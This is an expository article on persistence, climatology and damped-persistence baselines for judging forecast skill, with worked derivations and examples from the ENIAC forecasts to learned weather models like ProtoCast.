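# Persistence forecasts as a baseline, and how to tell when a model copies its input instead of forecasting

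## Persistence forecasts and how skill is measured against them

A persistence forecast is a forecast that a quantity's future value will equal its latest observed value. If a thermometer reads 12 °C at noon today, the persistence forecast for noon tomorrow is 12 °C. Statisticians call the same rule a "naive forecast" or "no-change forecast". It needs no model and no knowledge of the subject, and it is hard to beat when the quantity changes slowly. Weather and climate scientists therefore use it as a reference forecast, a simple forecast whose error they compare with that of a more elaborate one.

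When a quantity changes slowly, persistence is a demanding reference, but a model can also score well without predicting any change. Ocean temperatures barely change from one day to the next, and neighbouring frames of a video barely differ, so a model that returns the latest value it was given, or something very near it, will do well on most common measures of accuracy. Such a model is called a copier. Copiers, and models that look like them, turn up in space weather, in neural networks for time series, in the world models that predict what a robot will observe next, and in language models. How good a copier looks is mostly a matter of arithmetic and depends on which simple forecast serves as the reference.

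### Three simple forecasts

Meteorologists rely on persistence most for very short projections, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry. Persistence becomes easier to beat as the lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about, gets longer. For air temperature, almost no method beats it at a lead time of ten minutes, but almost any method does at ten days.

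For long lead times the natural simple forecast is climatology, the long-term average for the place and time of year. Its error depends on how the average is computed. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for weather models that learn from data, computed two versions from the years 1979 to 2016: a single mean over all times, and a separate mean for each of the 52 calendar weeks. For air temperature roughly a kilometre and a half above the ground, the single mean had a typical error of 5.51 degrees and the weekly means 3.50. Persistence fell between them, at 4.23 degrees three days ahead and 4.56 five days ahead. A model with an error of 4 degrees at three days would therefore beat persistence and the single mean, but not the weekly means.

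Damped persistence lies between the two. It takes the latest departure from average, called the anomaly, and shrinks it towards zero by a factor fitted to past data. If today is 6 degrees warmer than usual and the factor is 0.7, the forecast for tomorrow is 4.2 degrees warmer than usual. *Reference Forecasts*, a documentation page for climpred, a software library that scores climate predictions, describes the shrinkage as exponential in time. Forecasters have used the method for real forecasts as well as for comparison. Barnston et al. (2010) describe seasonal forecasts that took last month's sea surface temperature anomalies outside the tropics and let them fade with a time scale of three months, so that about 37% of an anomaly remained after three months.

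Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, cover all three with one formula, the average plus α times the latest anomaly. An α of 1 gives persistence, 0 gives climatology, and a value in between gives damped persistence. Some fields extend these baselines. Solar forecasters hold the state of the sky constant while the sun moves ("smart persistence"), and hurricane forecasters combine climatology with a storm's recent behaviour. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, added the month-to-month trend to build what they regarded as the best possible "no-skill" forecast.

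### Error, correlation and skill on ten days of temperatures

A small data set shows how the measures work. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, contains ten temperature forecasts and the observed temperatures, in degrees Celsius. The last row below adds the persistence forecast, which is the previous day's observation.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
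| Observed | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Persistence | n/a | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation. Over days 2 to 10, where both forecasts exist, it is 7.1 for the issued forecast and 27.7 for persistence. Taking square roots gives errors in degrees, 2.7 °C for the issued forecast and 5.3 °C for persistence. If the long-term average for the season is 14 °C, as the guide supposes, climatology has a mean squared error of 31.4.

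None of these numbers shows by itself whether 7.1 is good, since the same error would be poor on a tropical island and impressive in a Canadian spring. A skill score deals with this by placing the forecast on a scale between a reference and perfection. The general formula, which the Glossary of Meteorology also gives, is:

skill = (score of forecast − score of reference) / (score of perfect forecast − score of reference)

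A perfect forecast has a mean squared error of zero, so for that measure the formula reduces to one minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error. Skill against persistence uses persistence as the reference. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a model that copies its input, and negative for a forecast with a larger error than persistence. In the example it is 1 − 7.1/27.7, or 0.74.

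Explained variance, written R², is the same score with a constant forecast, the mean of the observations, as the reference. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) point out in *Persistence Floors* that hydrologists have long used it as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. An R² of 0.8 means that the forecast's squared error is 80% lower than the constant's. Over the nine days, the issued temperature forecast has an R² of 0.74 and persistence has an R² of 0.01. Copying yesterday's temperature during this short warm-up was therefore about as accurate as forecasting the nine-day mean every day, though nobody could have known that mean in advance.

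Correlation makes persistence look much better over the same nine days. It measures how closely the points on a plot of forecast against observation follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 0.86 for the issued forecast and 0.74 for persistence, even though persistence explains one per cent of the variance. The two measures differ because correlation ignores constant offsets and swings that are too large or too small. The temperatures were climbing, so yesterday's value was on average 2.8 degrees too cold, but this average error does not lower the correlation.

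The seasons can inflate correlation further, because any forecast that is warm in July and cold in January will correlate with the weather over a whole year. Forecasters therefore subtract the climate average from both the forecast and the outcome and correlate the anomalies, as the European forecasting centre ECMWF (2015) explains in its user guide. This removes credit for knowing the season, but a model can still get credit by copying today's anomaly.

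A skill score measured against persistence is undefined at a lead time of zero, because persistence is exactly right and the denominator is zero. At short lead times persistence is still very accurate, so even a good forecast may score badly. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) compared several cloud forecasts over twelve hours, including one from MEPS, a conventional weather model that did not start from the observed clouds. MEPS's anomaly correlation was low at the beginning and hardly changed, yet the model became skilful relative to persistence at the third hour because the clouds had drifted away from where persistence left them. A skill score can therefore rise with lead time simply because persistence is losing accuracy faster than the forecast.

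### What copying scores on a stationary series

Nine days are too few for general conclusions, but the expected scores of the simple forecasts can be derived from a series' variance σ² (its mean squared departure from average) and its autocorrelation ρ (its correlation with itself a given time earlier). The derivation assumes the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time.

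Let x be the latest anomaly and y the anomaly at the target time. Persistence forecasts y by x, so its mean squared error is the average of (y − x)². Expanding the square gives the average of y², plus the average of x², minus twice the average of xy. The first two are both σ², and the average of xy is ρσ² by the definition of autocorrelation. Hence:

copier's error = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Climatology forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is just σ², and its R² is 0. Dividing the copier's error by σ² and subtracting from one gives the copier's R²:

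copier's R² = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

Damped persistence forecasts αx for some factor α. Its error is σ²(1 − 2αρ + α²), which is smallest when α equals ρ. The best shrinkage factor is therefore the autocorrelation itself, and substituting it gives:

damped persistence's error = σ²(1 − ρ²), with an R² of ρ²

The table works these out for several values of ρ, with errors in units of σ².

| Autocorrelation ρ | Copier's error | Copier's R² | Damped persistence's error | Damped persistence's R² |
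|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Copying and climatology have equal squared error when the correlation ρ between today's value and the target is 0.5. Below that, the long-term average is the better guess and copying has a negative R². At ρ = 0, copying has twice climatology's squared error because it adds the randomness of today's value to that of the target. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, describe this maximum error as the mean difference between two weather states picked at random. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the maximum as a root-mean-square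 error, √2 times climatology's.

Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm used a simple model atmosphere in which each value is a fixed fraction of the one before plus fresh random noise (red noise). The autocorrelation ρ then decays geometrically, so persistence stops beating climatology at a definite lead time. With a fraction of 0.8 per step, persistence is better for 3.1 steps, and with 0.3 it is worse from the first step. They also split the error of a persistence forecast in two. The random part, σ²(1 − ρ²), comes from the noise. The systematic part, σ²(1 − ρ)², comes from failing to shrink the anomaly towards average, and damped persistence avoids it. This systematic error grows with the size of the starting anomaly, so it is zero when the starting value is average and largest after an extreme.

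The autocorrelation of a real series need not decay geometrically, so it has to be estimated from data at each lead time. Surazhsky and colleagues give an example from forecasts of the forces on a robot. On one of two tests, the published score for the persistence forecast implied an autocorrelation of 0.825 at one step. Geometric decay would lower it to 0.463 at four steps, below the crossover, but the published four-step score implied 0.620.

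Dutch temperatures fall on both sides of the crossover. Van den Dool and Nap (1981), in *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands*, note that persistence, the "lazy man's forecast", has high skill compared with climatology for tomorrow's weather. For monthly means, they correlated each month's temperature with the next month's at 15 stations. At De Bilt, an inland station with records from 1849, the correlation peaked at about 0.4 at the ends of winter and summer and was negligible in some other months. By the formulas above, copying last month's anomaly there has an R² of −0.2 at best, while damped persistence reaches 0.16. On a light-vessel 25 km out at sea, the correlation reached 0.60, which is high enough for copying to beat climatology.

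Whether persistence shows skill also depends on the score. When van den Dool and Nap classed months as cold, normal or warm and forecast that the class would persist, they beat chance by an average of six percentage points over 14 air-temperature records, even though most of the correlations were well under 0.5. Unlike squared error, a hit rate does not penalise a forecast more for missing by a wider margin.

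### Why a copier looks good at ρ = 0.9

An autocorrelation of 0.9 is common for a quantity sampled often. A model that copies its input then has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and an R² of 0.80. Damped persistence has an R² of 0.81 and the same correlation, since multiplying a forecast by a positive constant leaves correlation unchanged. In many fields, readers would take a correlation of 0.9 and an R² of 0.80 as evidence of a working model, and they couldn't tell from those two numbers alone that it was copying its input.

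Skill against persistence separates these cases more clearly than R² does. Copying the input scores 0, and damped persistence scores 1 − 0.19/0.20, or 0.05. A model with an R² of 0.90 has half the squared error of copying, so it scores 0.5. An increase in skill from 0 to 0.5 therefore corresponds to an increase in R² of only 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90. The R² range is even narrower at ρ = 0.99, where copying has an R² of 0.98 and a model with an R² of 0.97 has one and a half times the squared error of copying.

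Sampling more often raises the R² of a persistence forecast even when the underlying process is unchanged. If a red-noise series has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one day to the next, its autocorrelation from one hour to the next is about 0.996, and copying the previous hour's value gives an R² of 0.99. Differences in R² between studies with different time steps therefore largely reflect the time steps.

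The remedy reduces precision. As ρ approaches 1, the copier's error approaches zero, and that error is the denominator of the skill score. Surazhsky and colleagues point out that the score is therefore least stable where copying does best, and they recommend reporting it with an interval. A skill of −0.3 on a series with ρ = 0.999 may reflect a tiny absolute error, possibly smaller than the measuring instrument's noise.

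### The strongest reference gives the lowest score

Damped persistence, the best linear combination of climatology and persistence, is never worse than either on a stationary series, so it seems the obvious reference. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, made this case to weather forecasters, comparing the mean squared errors and resulting skill scores of all three. He wrote that forecasters generally agreed that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when climatology beats persistence, and for about as long that the combination beats both. He found it surprising that this had had so little effect on practice.

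The consequence for scores is mechanical. Skill is one minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error, so a smaller reference error means a lower skill for the same forecast. In the ten-day example, suppose that a long record had given a damping factor of 0.7. The forecast's own error stays at 7.1 throughout:

| Reference | Reference's mean squared error | Skill of the issued forecast |
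|---|---|---|
| Climatology (14 °C) | 31.4 | 0.77 |
| Persistence | 27.7 | 0.74 |
| Damped persistence (factor 0.7) | 19.3 | 0.63 |

Murphy expected many operational weather forecasts to have lower skill scores if forecasters adopted the combination of persistence and climatology as the reference. The formulas limit this loss for stationary series, because the combination, damped persistence, has at most a quarter less error than the better of persistence and climatology. The reduction is largest at ρ = 0.5, where persistence and climatology have equal error. Damped persistence is almost identical to persistence near ρ = 1 and to climatology near ρ = 0. A poor choice between persistence and climatology as the reference can change the skill score far more. At ρ = 0.9, climatology has five times the error of a model that copies its input, so the copier has a skill of 0.80 against climatology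 and 0 against persistence.

Plain persistence is still worth keeping as a reference because it has no parameters, so nobody can fit it badly or tune it to be weak. Surazhsky and colleagues keep it as their main reference for this reason and treat damped persistence as the stricter option. Voyant and colleagues add that a forecaster with no measurement history often has no alternative. Their paper also covers a two-lag autoregressive method and an average of several methods, each somewhat more accurate and somewhat less naive. If a reference is strengthened enough, it becomes a competing model and no longer measures zero skill. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* offers a workable minimum standard, counting a forecast as useful only while its error is lower than that of both persistence and climatology.

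Even a model with a small positive skill against persistence may have learned only that unusual values drift back towards average. Damped persistence predicts just this drift, and at ρ = 0.9 it has a skill of 0.05. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm quote van den Dool's argument that only forecasts better than persistence have skill in forecasting the rate of change, which he considered the essence of forecasting. That is true, but damped persistence also meets this condition.

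### Why a good forecast can stay close to its input

A forecast can stay close to the latest value without copying it, which follows from an exact identity about squared error.

Suppose a forecaster has some information, including the latest value x, and issues the forecast f for an outcome y. Under squared error the best possible f is the conditional expectation, the average of y over all situations in which the information would be the same; *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) contains the theorem. The copier's error splits as:

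y − x = (y − f) + (f − x)

Squaring and averaging gives the mean of (y − f)², the mean of (f − x)², and twice the mean of the product (y − f)(f − x). For a best estimate the product term vanishes. The forecaster knows f − x when issuing the forecast, and the remaining error y − f averages to zero in every situation that the information can distinguish. (If it did not, the forecaster could correct f and do better.) What remains is:

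mean of (y − x)² = mean of (y − f)² + mean of (f − x)²

The copier's squared error equals the forecast's squared error plus the mean squared distance between the forecast and the latest value. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) states the general result under the name "Pythagorean theorem", because the three quantities add up like the squared sides of a right triangle.

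The sum holds for damped persistence in the red-noise atmosphere at ρ = 0.9, where it is the best estimate. The forecast is 0.9 times the latest anomaly, so it differs from that anomaly by a tenth, a mean squared distance of 0.01σ². Adding this to the forecast's error of 0.19σ² gives the copier's error of 0.20σ². Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm split the error of persistence in the same way, into a random part (here 0.19σ²) and a systematic part (0.01σ²).

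Dividing the identity by the copier's error shows that, for a best estimate, skill against persistence equals the mean squared change that the forecast predicts divided by the mean squared change that occurs. If the information supports a skill of only 0.05, the root-mean-square size of the predicted changes must be 22% of that of the actual ones. On a plot with the observations, such a forecast would be hard to tell from a copy, but making its predicted changes larger would increase its error.

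The extreme case of this is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step with mean zero. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) gives the derivation. The value h steps ahead is the latest value plus h future steps, each of which averages zero, so the expected future value is the latest value at every lead time, and copying it is optimal. Only the variance grows, to h times that of one step. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) concludes that a complex model that appears to beat the no-change forecast on such a series has done so by chance, and lists stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to this behaviour.

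*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives an identity in which a forecast's mean squared error is the sum of the model's error relative to the conditional expectation and an unpredictable part. No forecast that uses only the allowed information can have a mean squared error below the unpredictable part. A forecast that uses information leaked from the future can have a lower error, in which case the identity fails.

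A more ordinary reason the copier's identity can fail is that the forecast is not a best estimate. In the ten-day temperatures, the issued forecast has a mean squared error of 7.1 and a mean squared distance of 31.9 from the previous day's value. These sum to 39.0, well above the copier's mean squared error of 27.7. The forecast was far better than copying, but it tended to overshoot. On day 5, for example, it jumped 9 degrees when the temperature rose 5. In hindsight, moving only 82% of the way from yesterday's value to the forecast would have reduced the error. Nine days are too few to establish a habit of overshooting, but the same result over several hundred days would.

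A forecast may stay near its input because the model has failed to learn or because the changes in the series are unpredictable. On a random walk, a network that has learned only to return the latest value issues the same forecasts as an ideal forecaster, and both have zero skill against persistence. No statistic computed from those forecasts and outcomes can separate them. Separating them takes other evidence, such as another forecaster doing better with the same information, or the results of running the same model on a series whose changes are predictable.

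## Global weather models against a no-change forecast

The first computer weather forecasts lost to persistence more often than they beat it. In the spring of 1950, Jule Charney's group of meteorologists ran four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an electronic computer at a US Army laboratory in Maryland. Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the results and judged them by comparing maps, without calculating error scores. Lynch (2008) re-created the four forecasts and calculated their error scores in *The ENIAC Forecasts*.

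The forecasts were of the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. This altitude is roughly 5.5 km, and the slope of the 500 hPa surface is closely related to the wind. The model had a single equation, in which the total spin of a parcel of air, including the part due to the Earth's rotation, stays constant as the parcel moves. Lynch followed the original algorithm but started from a modern reconstruction of the weather of early 1949, so his scores are for re-created forecasts that closely resemble the 1950 maps but do not match them exactly.

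| Start of forecast | Forecast's typical error (m) | Persistence's typical error (m) | Skill against persistence | Forecast's S1 score | Persistence's S1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 1949 | 113 | 95 | −0.41 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January 1949 | 99 | 115 | 0.26 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January 1949 | 93 | 89 | −0.09 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February 1949 | 82 | 81 | −0.02 | 39 | 50 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors, and the skill is calculated from them. Persistence had the smaller error in three of the four cases. But all four forecasts beat persistence on the S1 score, three of them clearly. S1 compares the differences between neighbouring grid points, which represent the slopes of the pressure surface, and a lower score is better.

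Much of the disagreement comes from a constant offset. The forecast heights were on average 31 to 56 metres too high in three cases and 35 metres too low in the fourth, while persistence was never off by more than 20 metres on average. S1 ignores an offset because it uses only differences between neighbouring points. With the average error removed from both forecasts, the typical errors are 98, 94, 86 and 72 metres for the model and 95, 115, 87 and 81 metres for persistence. The model then has the smaller error in three cases, though in one of them by only 1 metre.

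Lynch also recounts that Lewis Fry Richardson, who had attempted a weather forecast by hand decades earlier, showed the published maps to his wife Dorothy and asked whether the computed map or a no-change map was better in each case. She found the computed maps slightly better on average and definitely better for 31 January, although persistence had the lower root-mean-square error for that date.

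The ENIAC model used a persistence forecast along the edge of the map, where it held the heights at their starting values for the whole 24 hours. Lynch also reran the forecasts with a revised equation that restored a neglected term, and the errors fell to 107, 89, 88 and 72 metres, enough to beat persistence in three cases. In *M-ENIAC*, Brecht and Bihlo (2023) trained a neural network to satisfy the same physical law over the whole globe, which has no edge. They used only the equation and the starting map, without past weather data. The network beat persistence in all four cases, with errors of 66, 85, 78 and 68 metres. Its advantage over the ENIAC method may come as much from the revised equation and the missing edge as from the network.

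### How quickly a copied weather map goes wrong

Four winter days over North America and the North Atlantic are a small sample. *WeatherBench* scored the simple forecasts of the same quantity over the globe for 2017 and 2018. It reports geopotential, which is height multiplied by gravity, so dividing its figures by 9.81 converts them to metres.

| Forecast of 500 hPa height | Typical error (m²/s²) | Typical error (m) |
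|---|---|---|
| Persistence, 3 days ahead | 936 | 95 |
| Persistence, 5 days ahead | 1,033 | 105 |
| Climatology, one mean for all times | 1,075 | 110 |
| Climatology, a mean for each calendar week | 816 | 83 |

Weekly climatology becomes more accurate than persistence between one and two days ahead, but a single-mean climatology has still not done so at five days. When a paper reports that a model "beats climatology", it matters which one was used, because the single mean ignores the seasons and is easier to beat.

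The table also shows persistence error levelling off, growing by only ten metres between day three and day five. With the weekly means as climatology, the ceiling of √2 times climatology's error is about 118 metres, and persistence reaches 81% of it after three days and 90% after five. The formulas for a stationary series then imply an autocorrelation of 0.34 at three days and 0.20 at five. These figures are rough because they treat the whole globe as one series, but they agree with the crossover. Geometric decay to 0.34 at three days would pass the crossover value of 0.5 just before the second day.

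How quickly persistence loses accuracy depends on the place and season. Over the stormy ENIAC region in winter, its errors were 81 to 115 metres after one day, comparable to the global figure for three days. Over India the decline looks slower. *BharatBench* (2024), a benchmark for learned weather forecasts there, tested persistence out to 15 days. Its errors kept growing over that period and were about equal to those of weekly climatology at two to three days. Under the benchmark's criteria, a valuable forecast must beat persistence and both kinds of climatology.

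Raw R² makes a no-change forecast look better than it is, because the 500 hPa surface is much higher over the tropics than over the poles and any copied map gets that contrast right. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 2,605 m²/s² for the global 500 hPa geopotential field. With that standard deviation, a three-day-old map has an R² of about 0.87, even though weekly climatology is more accurate.

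### Why learned weather models begin close to a copy

Most of the well-known learned weather models take the present state of the atmosphere and predict the state a short time later. To forecast further ahead, they use their own output as the next input. The benchmark paper *WeatherBench 2* (2023) describes several of them. Ryan Keisler's graph neural network takes the states now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, has a similar structure on a finer grid. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and it reaches any lead time in the fewest possible steps. A 31-hour forecast, for example, takes one step each of 24, 6 and 1 hours.

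Large-scale weather changes little over six hours. If the autocorrelation of the 500 hPa height decayed geometrically at the rate implied above, it would be about 0.91 after six hours, and a forecast that copied its input would have an R² of 0.83 even after removing the climate average. Real weather maps change more smoothly than red noise, so both true values are probably higher. A network in training can therefore remove most of its error by learning to return its input, before it learns anything about how weather moves.

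Many designs make copying the input even easier by having the network predict only the change, which is then added to the current map. A network that predicts no change therefore issues a persistence forecast. One of the earliest learned global models, which Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer published in 2018, predicted the difference from one hour to the next. A recent example is ProtoCast, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting*. It reads twelve hourly maps and forecasts the next twelve hours, adding its predicted changes to the last observed map at all twelve lead times.

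Residual connections inside the network can have a similar effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so information can pass through many layers almost unchanged when the layers contribute little. An untrained network with such a path from input to output can score well, so it makes a useful control.

This design is reasonable. The ENIAC program also calculated a rate of change and added it to the current heights, as physics-based weather models generally do. A network that starts from persistence doesn't have to reproduce the whole map, most of which is already correct. But a low error after one step is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the weather.

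The data can also make both the model and the no-change forecast look more accurate at short lead times than they would be in operation. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. *WeatherBench 2* explains that the ERA5 map for midnight UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, while an operational forecast centre has only about three hours of later observations. A copied midnight map therefore already contains some information about the morning. For GraphCast, the starting hour changed the root-mean-square error by up to 5%.

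### What repeated steps do to a copier

A model that copies its input perfectly and is run repeatedly on its own output returns the starting map at every lead time, so its error equals that of persistence. Its skill against persistence stays at zero, but its error becomes easy to notice as lead time grows. After twelve six-hour steps, its typical error in the 500 hPa height is 95 metres, which is larger than the error of a forecast made from weekly averages.

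A model that only partly copies its input is harder to notice. For example, a wave in the 500 hPa surface might measure 5,000 km from crest to crest and move east at 1,000 km a day, while the model moves it at half that speed. After one six-hour step, the real wave has moved 250 km and the model's wave 125 km. The model looks excellent, with an R² of 0.98 and a skill against persistence of 0.75. After three days, its wave is 1,500 km behind. Its squared error is 2.6 times the variance of the wave, far worse than climatology, and its skill against persistence has dropped to 0.28. Charney's group saw a mild version of this in the forecast from 5 January 1949, which moved a deep depression over the United States too slowly.

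Developers can build this test into training. Keisler's network and GraphCast both trained on sequences of up to twelve steps, or three days, so a network that copied its input would have had the three-day persistence error during training. Another option is to forecast the distant target in one long step, so that copying the present map gives a poor forecast from the start of training. *WeatherBench* describes early experiments by Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori in which networks that predicted several days ahead directly did better than networks that reached the same lead time in one-day steps.

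Good models easily beat persistence. Martin and colleagues quote a typical seven-day error of 521 m²/s² for the main physics-based forecast from ECMWF, the European weather centre, and report that learned models now match or outperform the best physics-based models at this range. Persistence has about twice that error at five days, and its error does not fall between day five and day seven, so ECMWF's seven-day skill against persistence is roughly 0.75 or more.

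### Blurring is a different fault from copying

Learned weather maps often look too smooth because a network trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible futures. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The average of the two maps has a shallow depression on each track, although no real map would look like that. The blurring increases with lead time as the future becomes more uncertain. It is easy to mistake for copying, but a copied map stays as sharp as the observations, with its storms where they were at the start.

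We can calculate the difference exactly for the red-noise atmosphere. The table compares three forecasts at a lead time where the autocorrelation is 0.9, and at one long enough that it has fallen to zero. The simulated future comes from a model that uses the true rule and draws its own random noise. All entries are in units of the series' variance.

| Forecast | Variance of forecasts at ρ = 0.9 | Squared error at ρ = 0.9 | Variance of forecasts at long lead | Squared error at long lead |
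|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the latest value | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Best estimate (average future) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| One simulated future | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 2 |

A forecast that gives the best estimate loses variance with lead time and ends up as climatology. A copy of the input and a realistic simulation both keep the full variance, and at long lead times they have the same mean squared error, twice that of climatology. *WeatherBench* reports this behaviour in a network by Jonathan Weyn and colleagues, whose error approached that of persistence towards day 14, as expected for a model that keeps producing realistic weather. At very long lead times, a realistic model therefore can't be distinguished from a copier by its error, but it can be by its maps, because its storms have moved.

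At ρ = 0.9, a simulator that knows the exact rule has a squared error of 0.38 in the table, almost twice that of a copy, which gives it a skill against persistence of −0.9. The simulator's error comes from two sets of random noise, its own and nature's, while the copy's error comes from nature's noise and a small systematic error. A negative skill score for a single generated forecast can therefore mean that the model is realistic and the future is hard to predict. Averaging many simulated futures removes the extra noise. *WeatherBench 2* includes an average of 50 slightly different ECMWF forecasts and notes that it often scores very well on measures like squared error, although it is not a realistic forecast.

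### ProtoCast against the last observed map

Li and colleagues compare ProtoCast with other networks in their main results and with a persistence forecast in the supplement. The persistence forecast repeats the last observed map at each of the next twelve hours. The comparison with persistence covers a coarse global grid for 2017 and 2018, and a region of the western North Pacific and East Asia for 2023. Each score pools all lead times from one to twelve hours.

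| Quantity | R² of the copy | R² of ProtoCast | Skill of ProtoCast against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: air temperature at 2 m | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| Global: relative humidity | 0.764 | 0.962 | 0.84 |
| Global: wind at 10 m | 0.831 | 0.967 | 0.81 |
| Global: cloud cover | 0.670 | 0.820 | 0.45 |
| Pacific region: sea-level pressure | 0.935 | 0.990 | 0.84 |
| Pacific region: eastward wind | 0.826 | 0.948 | 0.70 |
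| Pacific region: northward wind | 0.761 | 0.939 | 0.74 |
| Pacific region: air temperature at 2 m | 0.930 | 0.994 | 0.92 |

ProtoCast starts from a copy of the input map, but it clearly does more than copy. Its R² for global temperature is only about 0.01 higher than the copy's, but its squared error is 87% lower.

That temperature result probably overstates the model's skill at forecasting weather, because a map copied from midday puts daytime temperatures at midnight when the lead time is twelve hours. A forecast that added the usual daily rise and fall to the last map would be harder to beat. Solar forecasters' smart persistence makes a similar adjustment for the movement of the sun. The problem disappears when the lead time is a whole number of days. For example, *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) describes a ten-day persistence forecast for Vancouver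 at 18:00 UTC on 29 June 2021, which uses the temperature there at 18:00 UTC on 19 June. Pooling the lead times also hides whether ProtoCast beats the copy one hour ahead, where the copy is most accurate.

Comparing the supplement with the main results shows that some of the older networks, which Li and colleagues retrained on the same data, had higher absolute errors than a copy of the last map. A ranking of the networks alone would not show this. For global temperature, the average absolute error was 1.37 degrees for SimVP and 1.50 for MAU, both networks for predicting video frames, and 1.29 for the copy. Both networks had lower squared temperature errors than the copy. The two measures probably give different results because the temperature changes little in most places over a few hours, so the copy is nearly exact there while a network is slightly wrong everywhere. Squared error gives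 more weight to the places where the temperature changed a lot. For cloud cover, SimVP's squared error was only 4% below that of the copy, and its absolute error was higher.

### Rain forecasts scored against chance and against persistence

Forecasters often score rain forecasts on a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than a certain amount fell. A common measure is the equitable threat score. It counts the hits, which are the occasions when rain was both forecast and observed, and all the occasions when rain was forecast, observed or both. It subtracts the number of hits a random forecast would get from each count, then divides the first by the second. Its reference forecast is therefore a random one.

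Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, compared this score with the odds ratio benefit skill score, which uses persistence as the reference. She applied both to invented cases and to the UK Met Office's 2006 forecasts of rain, cloud cover and visibility. The forecasts appeared less skilful when persistence was the reference.

Suppose rain falls on 30 days out of 100, and a model forecasts rain on 30 days and is right on 21 of them. Chance would give 9 hits, so the model's equitable threat score is (21 − 9)/(39 − 9), or 0.40. If 18 of the 30 wet days followed another wet day, persistence would score (18 − 9)/(42 − 9), or 0.27. The general skill formula, with persistence as the reference, then gives the model a skill of 0.175, compared with 0.40 against chance.

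Mittermaier also notes a drawback, which is that persistence adds a degree of freedom to the assessment because its own accuracy can vary a good deal for quantities like rain. If in another year the wet days came in long spells, so that rain followed rain on 24 of the 30, persistence would score 0.56. The same model with the same 21 hits would then have a skill of −0.35. A forecast centre that tracked its progress this way could appear to get worse because the weather had become more persistent. This is a reason to publish the persistence score next to the skill score. In an earlier conference abstract, *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, Mittermaier (2007) accepts that the stricter reference may make weather models look less good, and argues that an expensive model should have to prove more useful than the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

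### Damped persistence four weeks ahead

At lead times of weeks, plain persistence is too weak to be a useful baseline, so Martin and colleagues use damped persistence and climatology instead. The weather record since 1980 contains few independent examples of how one month leads to the next, so they ran an existing AI model of the atmosphere and ocean to generate about 15,000 years of artificial weather. They trained new models on this data to forecast in a single step the average temperature of a week centred 28 days ahead, then adjusted the models to the real record.

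The damped persistence baseline starts with the average of the seven days before the forecast, minus the usual value for the time of year. A regression, fitted separately for each grid cell and calendar month, predicts the later week's anomaly from this one. The regression line passes through zero, so its slope is the damping factor. Adding random noise, matched to the size of the regression's past errors, turns the single forecast into a range of possible outcomes.

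Their score, the continuous ranked probability score, generalises absolute error to forecasts that give a range of outcomes. The table gives the percentage by which each method improved on climatology in 2018 to 2022, with climatology meaning the observed outcomes of the previous 20 years. A negative number means the method did worse than climatology. The ECMWF and neural network forecasts are corrected for their average errors in past forecasts.

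| Method | Land | Ocean | Tropical ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped persistence | −9.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| ECMWF's 50 forecasts | −0.7 | 10.9 | 24.0 |
| Neural network, artificial then real weather | −2.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| Linear model, real weather only | 2.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
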